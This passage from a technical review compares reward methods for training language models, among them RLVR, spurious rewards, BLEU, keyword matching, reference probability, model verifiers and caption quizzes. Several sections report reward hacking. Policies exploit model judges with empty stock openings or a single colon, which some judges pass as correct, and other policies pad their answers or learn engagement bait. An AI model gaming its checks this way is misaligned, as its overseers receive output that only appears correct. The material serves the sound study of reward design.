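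Imitation also does better on hard mathematics than premise 1 implies. Fine-tuning on 5,000 worked solutions raised the AIME score of Yin and colleagues' base model from 7.7 to 14.8, slightly above the 14.3 it reached with RLVR. But the same fine-tuning lowered the model's MATH500 score from 71.6 to 65.8 and its score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 43.4 to 10.1. RLVR raised the MATH500 score and left the science score unchanged.

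Once trained, reward models add little time to reinforcement learning. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, a reward model made each training step about 8% slower than drawing rewards at random. The main expense is collecting human preferences, but developers can download reward models that others have already paid for. A small reward model may be enough. Yin and colleagues reached 54.0 on AlpacaEval 2 with one that had 3 billion parameters.

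A reward model's quality matters more than its size. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the same Llama model with three different reward models and got average chat scores of 39.0 with the strongest, 35.4 with their default and 14.8 with the weakest. A team whose language or field has no good reward model would therefore find premise 3 more convincing than these English-language benchmarks suggest.

This evidence makes it harder to judge whether reward models are easy to exploit. Yin and colleagues trained for only 60 rounds, and DeepSeek limited its preference rewards to 400 steps because it expected trouble after that. There were some early signs of exploitation. Jiang and colleagues saw responses keep getting longer under a reward model, and Bhaskar and colleagues found that their models learned "engagement bait". But in a human evaluation by Bhaskar and colleagues, people preferred the chat-trained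 model to a Llama model with almost nine times as many parameters. Short training against a good reward model evidently produces a model people like, but these experiments don't show how long that would last as training continued.

### Gains from random rewards

Premise 1 also assumes that the check causes the gains in mathematics. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) accept that RLVR works in domains with checkable answers but argue that researchers often overstate how much it helps. They describe three ways this happens.

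Some papers give the trained model more attempts per question than the base model, or test the two with different prompts and settings. Tu and colleagues retested published models under the same conditions. Open-RS3, a small reasoning model, scored 30.9 on AIME 2024 in the retest, compared with a reported 46.7. Across 14 comparisons, the reported score was higher than the retest in eight and lower in six. These comparisons cover only the trained models, so they show that scores are unreliable but do not directly measure how much training improved the models.

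A model can get more questions right by declining fewer of them. On a test of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, and a version trained with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions that both answered, accuracy was 17.4% before training and 17.1% after. A model that learned by imitation showed the same pattern, so RLVR is not the only cause.

**Leaked test questions.** Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80% of each problem and had them generate the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then produced the right final answer for 58% of MATH500 but for none of AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. A Llama model scored 2.8% and 0%. The Qwen model's pretraining data probably included much of MATH500.

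The most surprising evidence comes from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using rewards that had little or nothing to do with being right, and measured the gain on MATH-500:

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Required format only | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so its advantages should cancel out over many samples. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule. If the rule stops rewarding increases once a token's probability has grown by 20%, a token that starts at 0.1 reaches the limit at 0.12, but one that starts at 0.9 never reaches it because its probability would have to exceed 1. Random updates can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends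 to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code that it never runs, and the share of its answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from such rewards.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the result to leaked questions, and reproduced the gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not on a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that the Qwen model improved only slightly on LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which could mean that it had only learned the expected format. But leaks may not fully explain the gains. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, offer a model of why random rewards can also help on uncontaminated benchmarks. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026),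 random rewards can help when the starting model can already produce the useful behaviour and the prompt brings it out.

Some of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised ones. If a poor prompt lowers the base model's score, training can appear to add an ability that a better prompt would have revealed.

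*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, treats the explanation as unsettled but reports two findings that weaken the objection to premise 1. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, and on a clean benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. So the check does seem to matter when the model cannot rely on memory. The survey also found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, so the problem could affect a large part of the field.

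Even a gain that depends on the check may be narrower than it looks. Like Verma's model, the trained models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) did better than their base models when given one attempt per problem, but worse when given many. With 128 attempts per problem on one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. Better first attempts are still valuable to anyone who asks only once. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained models on two problems whose solutions can be checked exactly, one of them scheduling activities, and found that higher scores often came from superficial shortcuts.

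These findings also weaken the case *against* premise 1. Yin and colleagues got the near-tie between 79.8 and 79.2 with a Qwen model on MATH500, and none of their eight main runs used a random reward. They do report that reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% of answers, but they counted degenerate output, such as endlessly repeated text, as a reasoning error.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on open-ended prompts with either random rewards or a reward model. Its score on a mathematics test rose from 54.0 to 59.7 with random rewards and to 59.6 with the reward model, so the reward model's judgements apparently contributed nothing to that gain. (On the 7B model, neither reward helped with mathematics.) The open-ended average rose from 9.6 to only 11.0 with random rewards, but to 28.8 with the reward model. The open-ended gains therefore probably depend on what the reward measures,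 while a chat-trained model's gains in mathematics may not.

### The verifier's law and its critics

The AI researcher Jason Wei has given the best-known general argument for building more checks. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), he starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can confirm a finished grid. His law holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

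- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking one solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks quality.
- The check can rank solutions by how good they are.

Wei observes that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some of the work in advance, such as writing an answer key for a maths problem or a good set of tests for a program. On a hopeful reading, this extends to open-ended tasks, because somebody could write the equivalent of an answer key for a summary or a medical answer.

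But the list also shows why that is difficult. A language model acting as judge is fast, can grade many outputs at once and can score them on a scale. But people still disagree about what a good summary is, and the model's scores may not track quality closely. Wei also mentions tasks that are harder to check than to do. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes a moment to propose but years to test.

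Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks, and most benchmarks are easy to verify. He also notes that a benchmark without most of the properties that make a task easy to verify would struggle to become popular. That makes the evidence less persuasive, because even if AI had made plenty of progress on hard-to-verify tasks, researchers would rarely have recorded it.

Critics object that verification is not always easier than generation. The intuition that it is comes largely from NP, a class of problems whose solutions are, by definition, quick to check. Outside NP, verification can be harder than generation. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it will stop.

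One reply is that a checker need not handle every case. Someone who asks for a program that stops can reject any program that does not obviously stop. Similarly, a reviewer can judge most papers with far less work than it took to write them. For training, this means accepting false negatives to avoid false positives. This works well when many good outputs are easy to check, as with programs that stop. It may work less well for summaries or letters of condolence, where rejecting everything hard to assess would probably teach the policy to write only the plainest and safest text.

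Reviewers can also do their job without finding every mistake, because most authors are not trying to fool them. Training tests a check more severely. Even the short runs by Yin and colleagues sampled about 61,000 outputs each, and the check has to be right about outputs its designers did not anticipate.

### As hard to fool as an answer key

Checking responses against an answer key is less accurate than its reputation suggests, but conveniently, the errors tend to be rejections of correct answers rather than acceptances of wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no incorrect ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones. Other rules are much too strict. In one audit, four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and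 95.2% of answers that gave the reference answer in a different form.

Premise 4 therefore does not require a check that is always right. A check could reject a fair number of good summaries and still be useful, as long as the policy could not find bad ones that pass. Judges are vulnerable to such exploitation, and Gupta and Joshi note that attackers have got some judges to approve a response that was only a single colon.

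A test on a fixed set of outputs may not reveal such weaknesses, because the policy's outputs change as it improves. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier working without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model, but only 17% from a strong one. That study did not involve reinforcement learning, but a policy gets stronger during training, so its wrong answers could become harder to detect.

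## Rewards that compare an output with a reference answer

Developers can pair an open-ended prompt with a reference answer, usually a good response from a person or a stronger language model, and reward the policy when its output matches. Deciding what counts as a match is the hard part, because two good outputs may share very few words.

Researchers have tried at least five ways to score an output against a reference answer. A program can count the words or the key terms that the two share, or it can measure the probability that the policy assigns to the reference. A second model can judge whether the two answers agree. Developers can also turn the task into a choice between two finished answers, so that the policy only has to pick a letter.

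### Counting shared words

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, and ROUGE, its counterpart in summarisation, both count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. BLEU measures precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, give the usual formula:

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\Big), \qquad \mathrm{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

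- $p_n$ is the share of the output's n-grams that the reference contains. Each n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so repeating a matching word doesn't help.
- $w_n$ is a weight, usually a quarter for each length, which makes the exponential a geometric mean.
- BP is the brevity penalty, where $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ the length of the reference. Without it, a policy could score well by writing a few safe words.

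ROUGE measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the output contains:

$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{\text{n-grams that the output and the reference share}}{\text{n-grams in the reference}}$$

Take the closed bridge again, with the reference "The bridge closes to cars on 3 March for nine months." Here are two outputs:

- **Near-copy:** The bridge closes to cars on 3 May for nine months.
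- **Paraphrase:** Drivers cannot use the bridge from 3 March until about December.

| Output | True? | Single words shared | Pairs of words shared | Simplified BLEU | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | No | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Paraphrase | Yes | 4 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

The simplified BLEU is the geometric mean of the two shares. The brevity penalty is 1 because all three sentences have 11 words. Full BLEU would score the paraphrase even lower, because it shares no run of three words with the reference. If both outputs appeared in one GRPO group, the update would make the wrong date more probable.

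BLEU did surprisingly well in tests by Chang and colleagues. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' responses, and checked how often BLEU gave the higher score to the response the user preferred. With five references from other language models, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time. Two strong reward models reached 76.7% and 77.6%, though the paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the better one. Always choosing the longer response matched the users' preferences 65.1% of the time.

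Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the references. A single reference from a leading model gave over 72% agreement, but one from a model with half a billion parameters gave 60.9%, which is worse than choosing the longer response. Very long references also lowered agreement, probably because their many unmatched words outweighed the informative ones.

BLEU probably does well here because real chatbot responses rarely differ only by a single wrong date. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for the world population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English. The better response gave the right figure under a heading for each language, so it shared more text with the reference than the worse response, which got the figure wrong. A response based on a misreading of the request tends to use the wrong words, and BLEU can detect that even though it doesn't measure meaning.

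Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. From a pool of 50,000 prompts, most of them about writing, they chose the 5,000 on which the starting model's outputs had the lowest BLEU scores. The table shows averages over four chat benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge:

| Starting model | Before | Imitating the references | BLEU as reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
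| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

With random rewards, the 7B Qwen model scored only 35.3 and the 3B model got worse, so the gains seem to come from BLEU. On Llama, which Chang and colleagues had first fine-tuned on the full pool, imitation did slightly better than either reward.

Two of the paper's authors also compared 120 pairs of outputs from the 7B models trained with BLEU and with the reward model. One rated the BLEU-trained model's output as better or tied in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. The second annotator preferred the output of the model trained with the reward model in the remaining 47.5%, so there may still be a real difference in quality.

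Jiang and colleagues got weaker results from BLEU. Using 10,000 prompts and references from GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-7B scored 31.6 on their open-ended average when trained with BLEU as the reward, and 36.3 when trained to imitate the same references. The choice of prompts may explain some of this. Chang and colleagues trained on prompts where the starting model's outputs had little in common with the reference, and for such prompts more overlap may well mean a better answer. Once the policy writes competent text, the remaining differences in overlap mostly reflect wording.

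Researchers had already trained summarisers on ROUGE and captioners on CIDEr, a similar measure for image captions. This training produced disfluent text and was often unstable. Chang and colleagues credit their better results to stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. These improvements do not change what BLEU measures, so a policy trained for long enough could still learn to copy the reference's phrasing and neglect its facts.

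### Key terms and style checks

Most words in a reference carry little of its meaning, so a natural improvement is to count only the ones that do. Jiang and colleagues call their version reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards (RLVRR). Before training, a language model prepares each reference in three steps:

1. It lists the key points that a response must address.
2. For each key point, it picks out keywords of one or two words from the reference. These make up about 15% of the text.
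3. It writes small Python functions that test the style of a response, such as its length and use of headings, and gives each function a weight.

No language model takes part in scoring after that. For each key point $m$, a program finds the keywords in the reference $z$ and in the output $y$, keeping their order and any repeats. This gives two sequences, $K_z^m$ and $K_y^m$. The content reward is

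$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\mathrm{len}\big(\mathrm{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)\big)}{\max\big(\mathrm{len}(K_z^m),\, \mathrm{len}(K_y^m)\big)}$$

where $M$ is the number of key points and LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest list of keywords that occurs in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. The total reward is the average of the content reward and the weighted style score. When a prompt has several references, each key point uses the one that matches best.

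Suppose that the key point is when the bridge closes and for how long, and that the keywords are "3 March" and "nine months", in that order:

| Output | Keywords found | Content reward |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge closes to cars on 3 May for nine months. | nine months | 0.5 |
| Drivers cannot use the bridge from 3 March until about December. | 3 March | 0.5 |
| For nine months from 3 March, cars cannot cross the bridge. | nine months, 3 March | 0.5 |
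| The bridge will stay open on 3 March and for nine months after that. | 3 March, nine months | 1 |

The false near-copy no longer scores higher than the paraphrase, which is an improvement over BLEU. But two true sentences only tie with the near-copy, one because it says "December" and the other because it changes the order. A sentence that denies the closure scores highest.

Jiang and colleagues compared this reward with several others, using the same 10,000 prompts and GRPO throughout. The scores are averages over five open-ended benchmarks:

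| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Imitation of the references, no reinforcement learning | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Rubric, with GPT-4o-mini as judge | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |

RLVRR beats the reward model by about 2.5 points on both the 3B and 7B models. About three quarters of the lead on the 3B model and four fifths on the 7B model come from IFEval and FollowBench, which test whether a response meets stated constraints. A reward that includes checks on length and format would probably help there. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole responses, RLVRR leads by only 0.8 to 1.6 points.

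The choice of keywords mattered much less than the form of the comparison. Picking 15% of the words at random, after removing very common ones, still gave the 3B model an average of 27.0. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the longest common subsequence with the percentage of keywords present, the policy wrote extremely long responses to cover as many keywords as possible. The average fell to 17.8, no better than the 18.1 obtained with no content reward. The original formula divides by the length of the longer of the two sequences, so an output that keeps repeating keywords loses reward.

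This penalizes padding, but not answers that negate the reference's claims. Training probably gives a policy little incentive to contradict the reference, since a starting model with knowledge of the subject will usually use the keywords in true sentences. The risk is greater for claims that the policy cannot get right on its own, because the reward depends only on the words.

### The probability of the reference

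Another approach avoids comparing two texts at all. The policy already assigns a probability to every possible answer, including the reference, and that probability can serve as the reward. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. It works like this:

1. The policy reads a question $x$ and writes out its reasoning $z$.
2. Where the policy would normally write its answer, the program inserts the reference answer $y^*$.
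3. The reward is the probability that the policy gives to the reference at that point, $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$.

VeriFree gives more reward to reasoning that makes the reference answer $y^*$ more probable. If a verifier accepts only the string $y^*$, the probability that the policy writes it after reasoning $z$, $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$, equals the average reward that the verifier would give. Ordinary RLVR estimates this average by sampling an answer, while VeriFree calculates it directly. Zhou and colleagues prove that this makes VeriFree's training signal no noisier than that of ordinary RLVR, and usually less noisy.

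The equivalence fails when more than one answer is correct. If the reference is 8/5 and the policy would write "1.6" 90% of the time and "8/5" 10% of the time, a verifier that accepts both gives an average reward of 1, but VeriFree gives 0.1. Training then teaches the policy to prefer fractions, which does little harm. For a wedding toast, however, the reference is one of an enormous number of good answers, and nearly all the others add nothing to the reward.

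A separate problem is that the probability of a reference answer falls as the answer gets longer, because it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a seven-token answer has a probability of 0.48 and a hundred-token answer about 0.00003. Zhou and colleagues left out prompts whose references were longer than seven tokens.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, removed that limit by averaging the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. They give the example of a three-token reference whose first token has a probability of either 0.01 or 0.05, while the other two stay at 0.7 and 0.9. The product changes fivefold, but the average only moves from 0.54 to 0.55. A single unexpected synonym therefore matters much less. They also subtract a baseline:

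$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{i} p_i, \qquad \hat{r} = \mathrm{clip}\big(r - r',\, 0,\, 1\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token of the reference after the reasoning, $|y^*|$ is the number of tokens in the reference, and $r'$ is the same average without reasoning. Clipping keeps the result between 0 and 1. Some references are easy to guess from the question, and subtracting $r'$ keeps the policy from getting credit for those.

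Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions from outside mathematics and tested it on seven reasoning benchmarks, three of them mathematical:

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.9 |
| VeriFree | 49.4 |
| Model verifier (General Reasoner) | 52.0 |
| Rule verifier | 52.6 |
| RLPR | 53.6 |

When they multiplied the probabilities again, the score on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, dropped from 55.4 to 33.5. The lead over the rule verifier is only one point here, but 3.8 points on a Llama model. The VeriFree score comes from their own rerun. In the original paper, VeriFree with the smallest Qwen3 model scored 46.9 on a multi-subject exam, against 47.0 with a model verifier.

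Both methods grade the reasoning and ignore the answer the policy would have given. This makes sense for an exam question, because good reasoning usually leads to a good answer. But with a letter of condolence, most of the work is in writing the letter itself, and both methods replace it with someone else's letter before calculating the reward. RLPR then adjusts the probability of the whole response, including the policy's own answer, even though that answer had no effect on the reward.

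Jiang and colleagues tried RLPR on open-ended prompts. It scored 27.5 with the 3B model and 36.7 with the 7B model, less than a point above imitating the same references. Both methods raise the probability of a particular text, so they may have taught the policy much the same thing.

### A model that decides whether two answers match

All the rewards described so far handle paraphrases poorly, but language models are good at recognising them. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gave a model verifier the question, the reference answer and the last line of the policy's response, and had it judge whether the two answers matched. The reward was either the yes-or-no verdict or, in a "soft" version, the probability that the verifier assigned to a match.

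The researchers took their questions from two Chinese collections. One has 773,000 school maths problems, whose answers often include explanations or several parts. The other has 638,000 college exam questions in at least 48 subjects. These were originally multiple-choice, and the researchers removed the wrong options. By their count, only 60.3% of the maths problems and 45.4% of the college questions had answers that a rule could check.

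A large judge is expensive to run during training, so Su and colleagues trained a smaller one. They ran reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, saved 160,000 of its verdicts, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce them. The small verifier then supplied the reward for a fresh policy, Qwen2.5-7B, which started at 43.4% on the maths problems and 15.0% on the college questions. The comparison was with a rule that passed any response containing the reference answer:

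| Training prompts | Maths, rule | Maths, model verifier | College, rule | College, model verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2 | 63.4 | 26.2 | 30.8 |
| 60,000 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 20.1 | 33.3 |
| 100,000 | 51.7 | 65.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 |

With the rule, more training eventually undid most of the progress on the college questions. The earlier finding on competition mathematics was the opposite, as the policy exploited the model verifier but the rule remained reliable. The likely reason is that competition answers are short and standard, so a rule makes few mistakes, whereas on the college questions it rejects many correct answers that are worded differently. Word overlap did even worse. One run used Jaccard similarity, the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts together, and ended at 16.6% on the college questions, while the same algorithm reached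 26.3% with the yes-or-no rule.

Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in the published version of *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that their 7B policy beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct by 8.6 points. A policy can outperform the model used to train its verifier because the correct answers come from the people who wrote the exams. The verifier only has to recognise whether an output matches the reference answer, which is easier than answering the question.

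The 2025 scores come from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the same model whose verdicts trained the verifier, so a policy that learned to exploit that model's errors could score well on the test too. Su and colleagues compared its verdicts with GPT-4o's and found a Cohen's kappa above 0.86, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. But they used ordinary responses, and the result may not hold for the strange ones that training can produce.

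Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found out how large those blind spots are after one of their training runs collapsed. Their judge was also Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with the reference answer in its prompt. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, while its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. The policy had begun to write only a stock phrase of the kind that introduces a solution, without solving the problem, and the judge kept marking these responses as correct.

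They then tested a range of judges on ten such empty replies, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and generic openings. None of these contains an answer, so every pass is a false positive. The rates below cover five sets of questions, three of them mathematical:

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one reply on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
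| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Su and colleagues' 7B verifier | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same verifier with added negative examples | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The 72B Qwen model agreed closely with human graders on ordinary responses (a kappa of 0.88), but it passed two thirds of the empty replies. High agreement with people therefore doesn't show that a judge is safe to train against. The highest pass rates for empty replies matter more than the averages, because a policy needs to find only one such reply that the judge passes.

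Larger judges weren't reliably more resistant either. Among the Qwen models, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters best balanced accuracy and resistance. Asking a judge to reason before its verdict and taking the majority of five verdicts cut the 72B model's average rate to 50.9% but raised the 7B model's to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the prompt helped more, cutting the 72B model's rate on grade-school maths from 87.6% to zero. This suggests that the judge had been reacting to the question as well as comparing the answers. On a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

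Zhao and colleagues fixed this by training a new 7B verifier on examples of the problem. They had GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 of the training questions, kept only the first sentence of each response, and labelled these sentences as wrong. They then added them to the 160,000 verdicts from Su and colleagues to form the verifier's training set. The new verifier's agreement with human graders was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the original, so it had not simply become stricter.

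Most of the improvement came before the repair, however, when Su and colleagues' training cut the rate for a 7B model from 12.6% to 1.1%. This may be because the verdicts came from a real training run that included some odd responses. The new examples removed most of what remained. Zhao and colleagues kept the test replies out of the new training data, but both sets consist of openings with nothing after them. A policy in training could still find a different kind of empty or wrong answer that passes.

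### Choosing instead of writing

The last approach changes the task so that a program can again check the answer exactly. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) started from about 20,000 prompts, each with two responses, one of which an existing dataset marked as better. They put the two responses in random order, labelled them A and B, and asked the policy to reason about which was better and then give its letter. A program compared that letter with the letter of the response the dataset marked as better.

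Comparing an output with an answer key is fully repeatable and rule-based, but the key records only one preference. The three readers of the bridge summaries would each have written a different key. The reward is also noisy even when the key is right, because a policy that guesses between two options earns full reward half the time, however bad its reasoning.

The larger doubt is whether learning to choose teaches a model to write. Zhang and colleagues first trained on the choices alone and saw the length of the policy's responses collapse. That is hardly surprising on the training prompts, where a single letter is all the task requires, but they judged it a serious restriction on how the model responded. They therefore added some ordinary training with a reward model:

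$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{reward for the correct letter}\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{reward-model score of a written response}\big]$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.1 and used written responses to only 5% of another collection of about 20,000 prompts. They compared this mixture with a reward model alone on all the prompts in that collection. The scores are averages over seven open-ended benchmarks:

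| Starting model | Before | Reward model alone | Choices plus a little reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 |

The first two models, which write out their reasoning before answering, each gained more than two points from the choices, while the third, which does not, gained only half a point. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model needs strong reasoning to benefit. This fits one plausible explanation, that choosing may help with writing because the policy practises working out what a user wants and can then use the same reasoning to plan a response.

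Direct preference optimisation trains on the same pairs without any new attempts by the policy, making the preferred response more probable and the other less so. The 14B reasoning model reached only 33.77 with this method, so the preferences alone do not explain the gain.

The main comparisons leave out a run with only the 5% of written prompts and no choices, which would show what the choices add. A small amount of training with a reward model might work better than a large amount. On the Llama model, the full amount improved the average by 0.04 points, and scores on some benchmarks fell. The results suggest that learning to choose can improve a model's writing when the model also practises writing, but they don't show that learning to choose is enough on its own.

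### The reference as the standard

All five methods use the reference as the standard for a good response. BLEU gives its top score to an exact copy, so a response loses reward for every change, even if it improves on the reference. RLVRR allows more rewording but gives no credit for a useful fact that the reference lacks, and may subtract reward if the fact makes the response too long. RLPR rewards whatever reasoning leads to the reference. A verifier fails an answer that corrects a mistake in the answer key. In the multiple-choice version, a policy gets zero reward for choosing the other response, even when there is a good reason to prefer it.

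Treating the reference as the best possible answer is mostly harmless for questions with a known answer, because an output can't improve on a correct one. For open-ended tasks, the policy's quality is likely to depend on who or what wrote the references. When Jiang and colleagues used Llama-3-70B-Instruct instead of GPT-4o-mini to write the references and extract the keywords, the 3B model's average score fell from 31.1 to 28.9.

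Using several references should help, since a response then needs to resemble only one of them. Chang and colleagues found that training with five references beat training with most single references. But Jiang and colleagues gained just 0.4 points from three references instead of one. Several references may add little if they all make the same choices about content and order.

Most of the evidence that policies can learn from references also comes from very short ones. Jiang and colleagues report that the answers in earlier work on model verifiers and probability rewards were nearly 10 words long. Su and colleagues used longer school maths answers, averaging 34 to 54 words depending on the level, compared with about one word in the standard maths benchmarks. Even these answers are much shorter than an essay, and the verifier in that study saw only the last line of each response.

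BLEU and RLVRR have been properly tested on full-length responses, but they count words and can give a false sentence a high score. Model verifiers can recognise a paraphrase, but they have succeeded only on questions where it is clear what counts as a match. For example, two exam answers match if they name the same enzyme. Two letters of condolence usually wouldn't match even if both were good, so a verifier comparing one with the other would reject a good letter.

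## Rewarding a caption for what a reader can learn from it

Training captioners on CIDEr, an overlap score for captions, became common after Rennie and colleagues published self-critical sequence training in 2017. This method compares each caption's score with the score of the caption the model would write if it always chose the most probable next word. Like other overlap rewards, CIDEr tended to produce disfluent text and gave no credit for true details missing from the references. The second problem matters more now that developers want captions of several hundred words, often to train other models.

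A reward can instead measure how useful a caption is for answering questions about the image. Someone who reads an accurate and detailed caption should be able to answer them without seeing the image. Fisch and colleagues used such a reward in 2020, and *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to RLVR.

### A quiz about an image the reader cannot see

The policy in CapRL is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model from Alibaba that accepts images as well as text. Training works like this:

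1. The policy looks at an image and writes several captions.
2. A text-only language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reads a caption and answers multiple-choice questions about the image, which it never sees.
3. A program compares each answer with the answer key and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
4. The average is the caption's reward in GRPO.

As a formula, the reward for a caption $c$ is

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[M(c,\ \mathrm{shuffle}(q_k)) = a_k\big]$$

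where $M$ is the text-only reader, $q_k$ is a question drawn at random from those for the image, $a_k$ is its correct answer, and the bracket counts 1 when the two match. The program shuffles the options each time because language models tend to favour certain positions. Asking only one question per caption gave a noisier reward and slightly worse captions than asking four.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote five questions with answers for each image. Some questions are easy to answer without the image, such as the colour of a fire engine, so a caption can earn reward on them whatever it says. To remove these, Xing and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-3B try every question four times with the image and four times without. They kept the questions that it usually got right with the image and usually got wrong without it, which left about 75,000 images. In a test on 20,000 examples, training on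 the rejected questions gave captions that scored 1.1 points lower.

The policy starts from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the same model used in the filter, so it could already answer nearly all the surviving questions when given the image. CapRL therefore probably improves how fully the policy describes an image more than how well it perceives one. This may be why so few questions are enough. With one question per image, the average over five benchmarks rose from 40.6 to 48.0, and with three it rose to 48.5. The policy writes its caption without access to the question, so it does best by describing everything.

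### Quiz results and judge rewards

Xing and colleagues tested the captions with Prism, an evaluation in which a text-only model again answers questions from a caption alone. These are averages over 11 benchmarks:

| Captioner | Reward in training | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | None | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Score from UnifiedReward, a reward model | 38.4 |
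| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Score from Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Quiz (CapRL) | 48.3 |

After training, the small model's captions were as useful as those of a model 24 times its size. Scores rose most on infographics, from 40.2 to 64.8, because these images are full of names and numbers that the model can copy into a caption. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, the score rose by less than a point.

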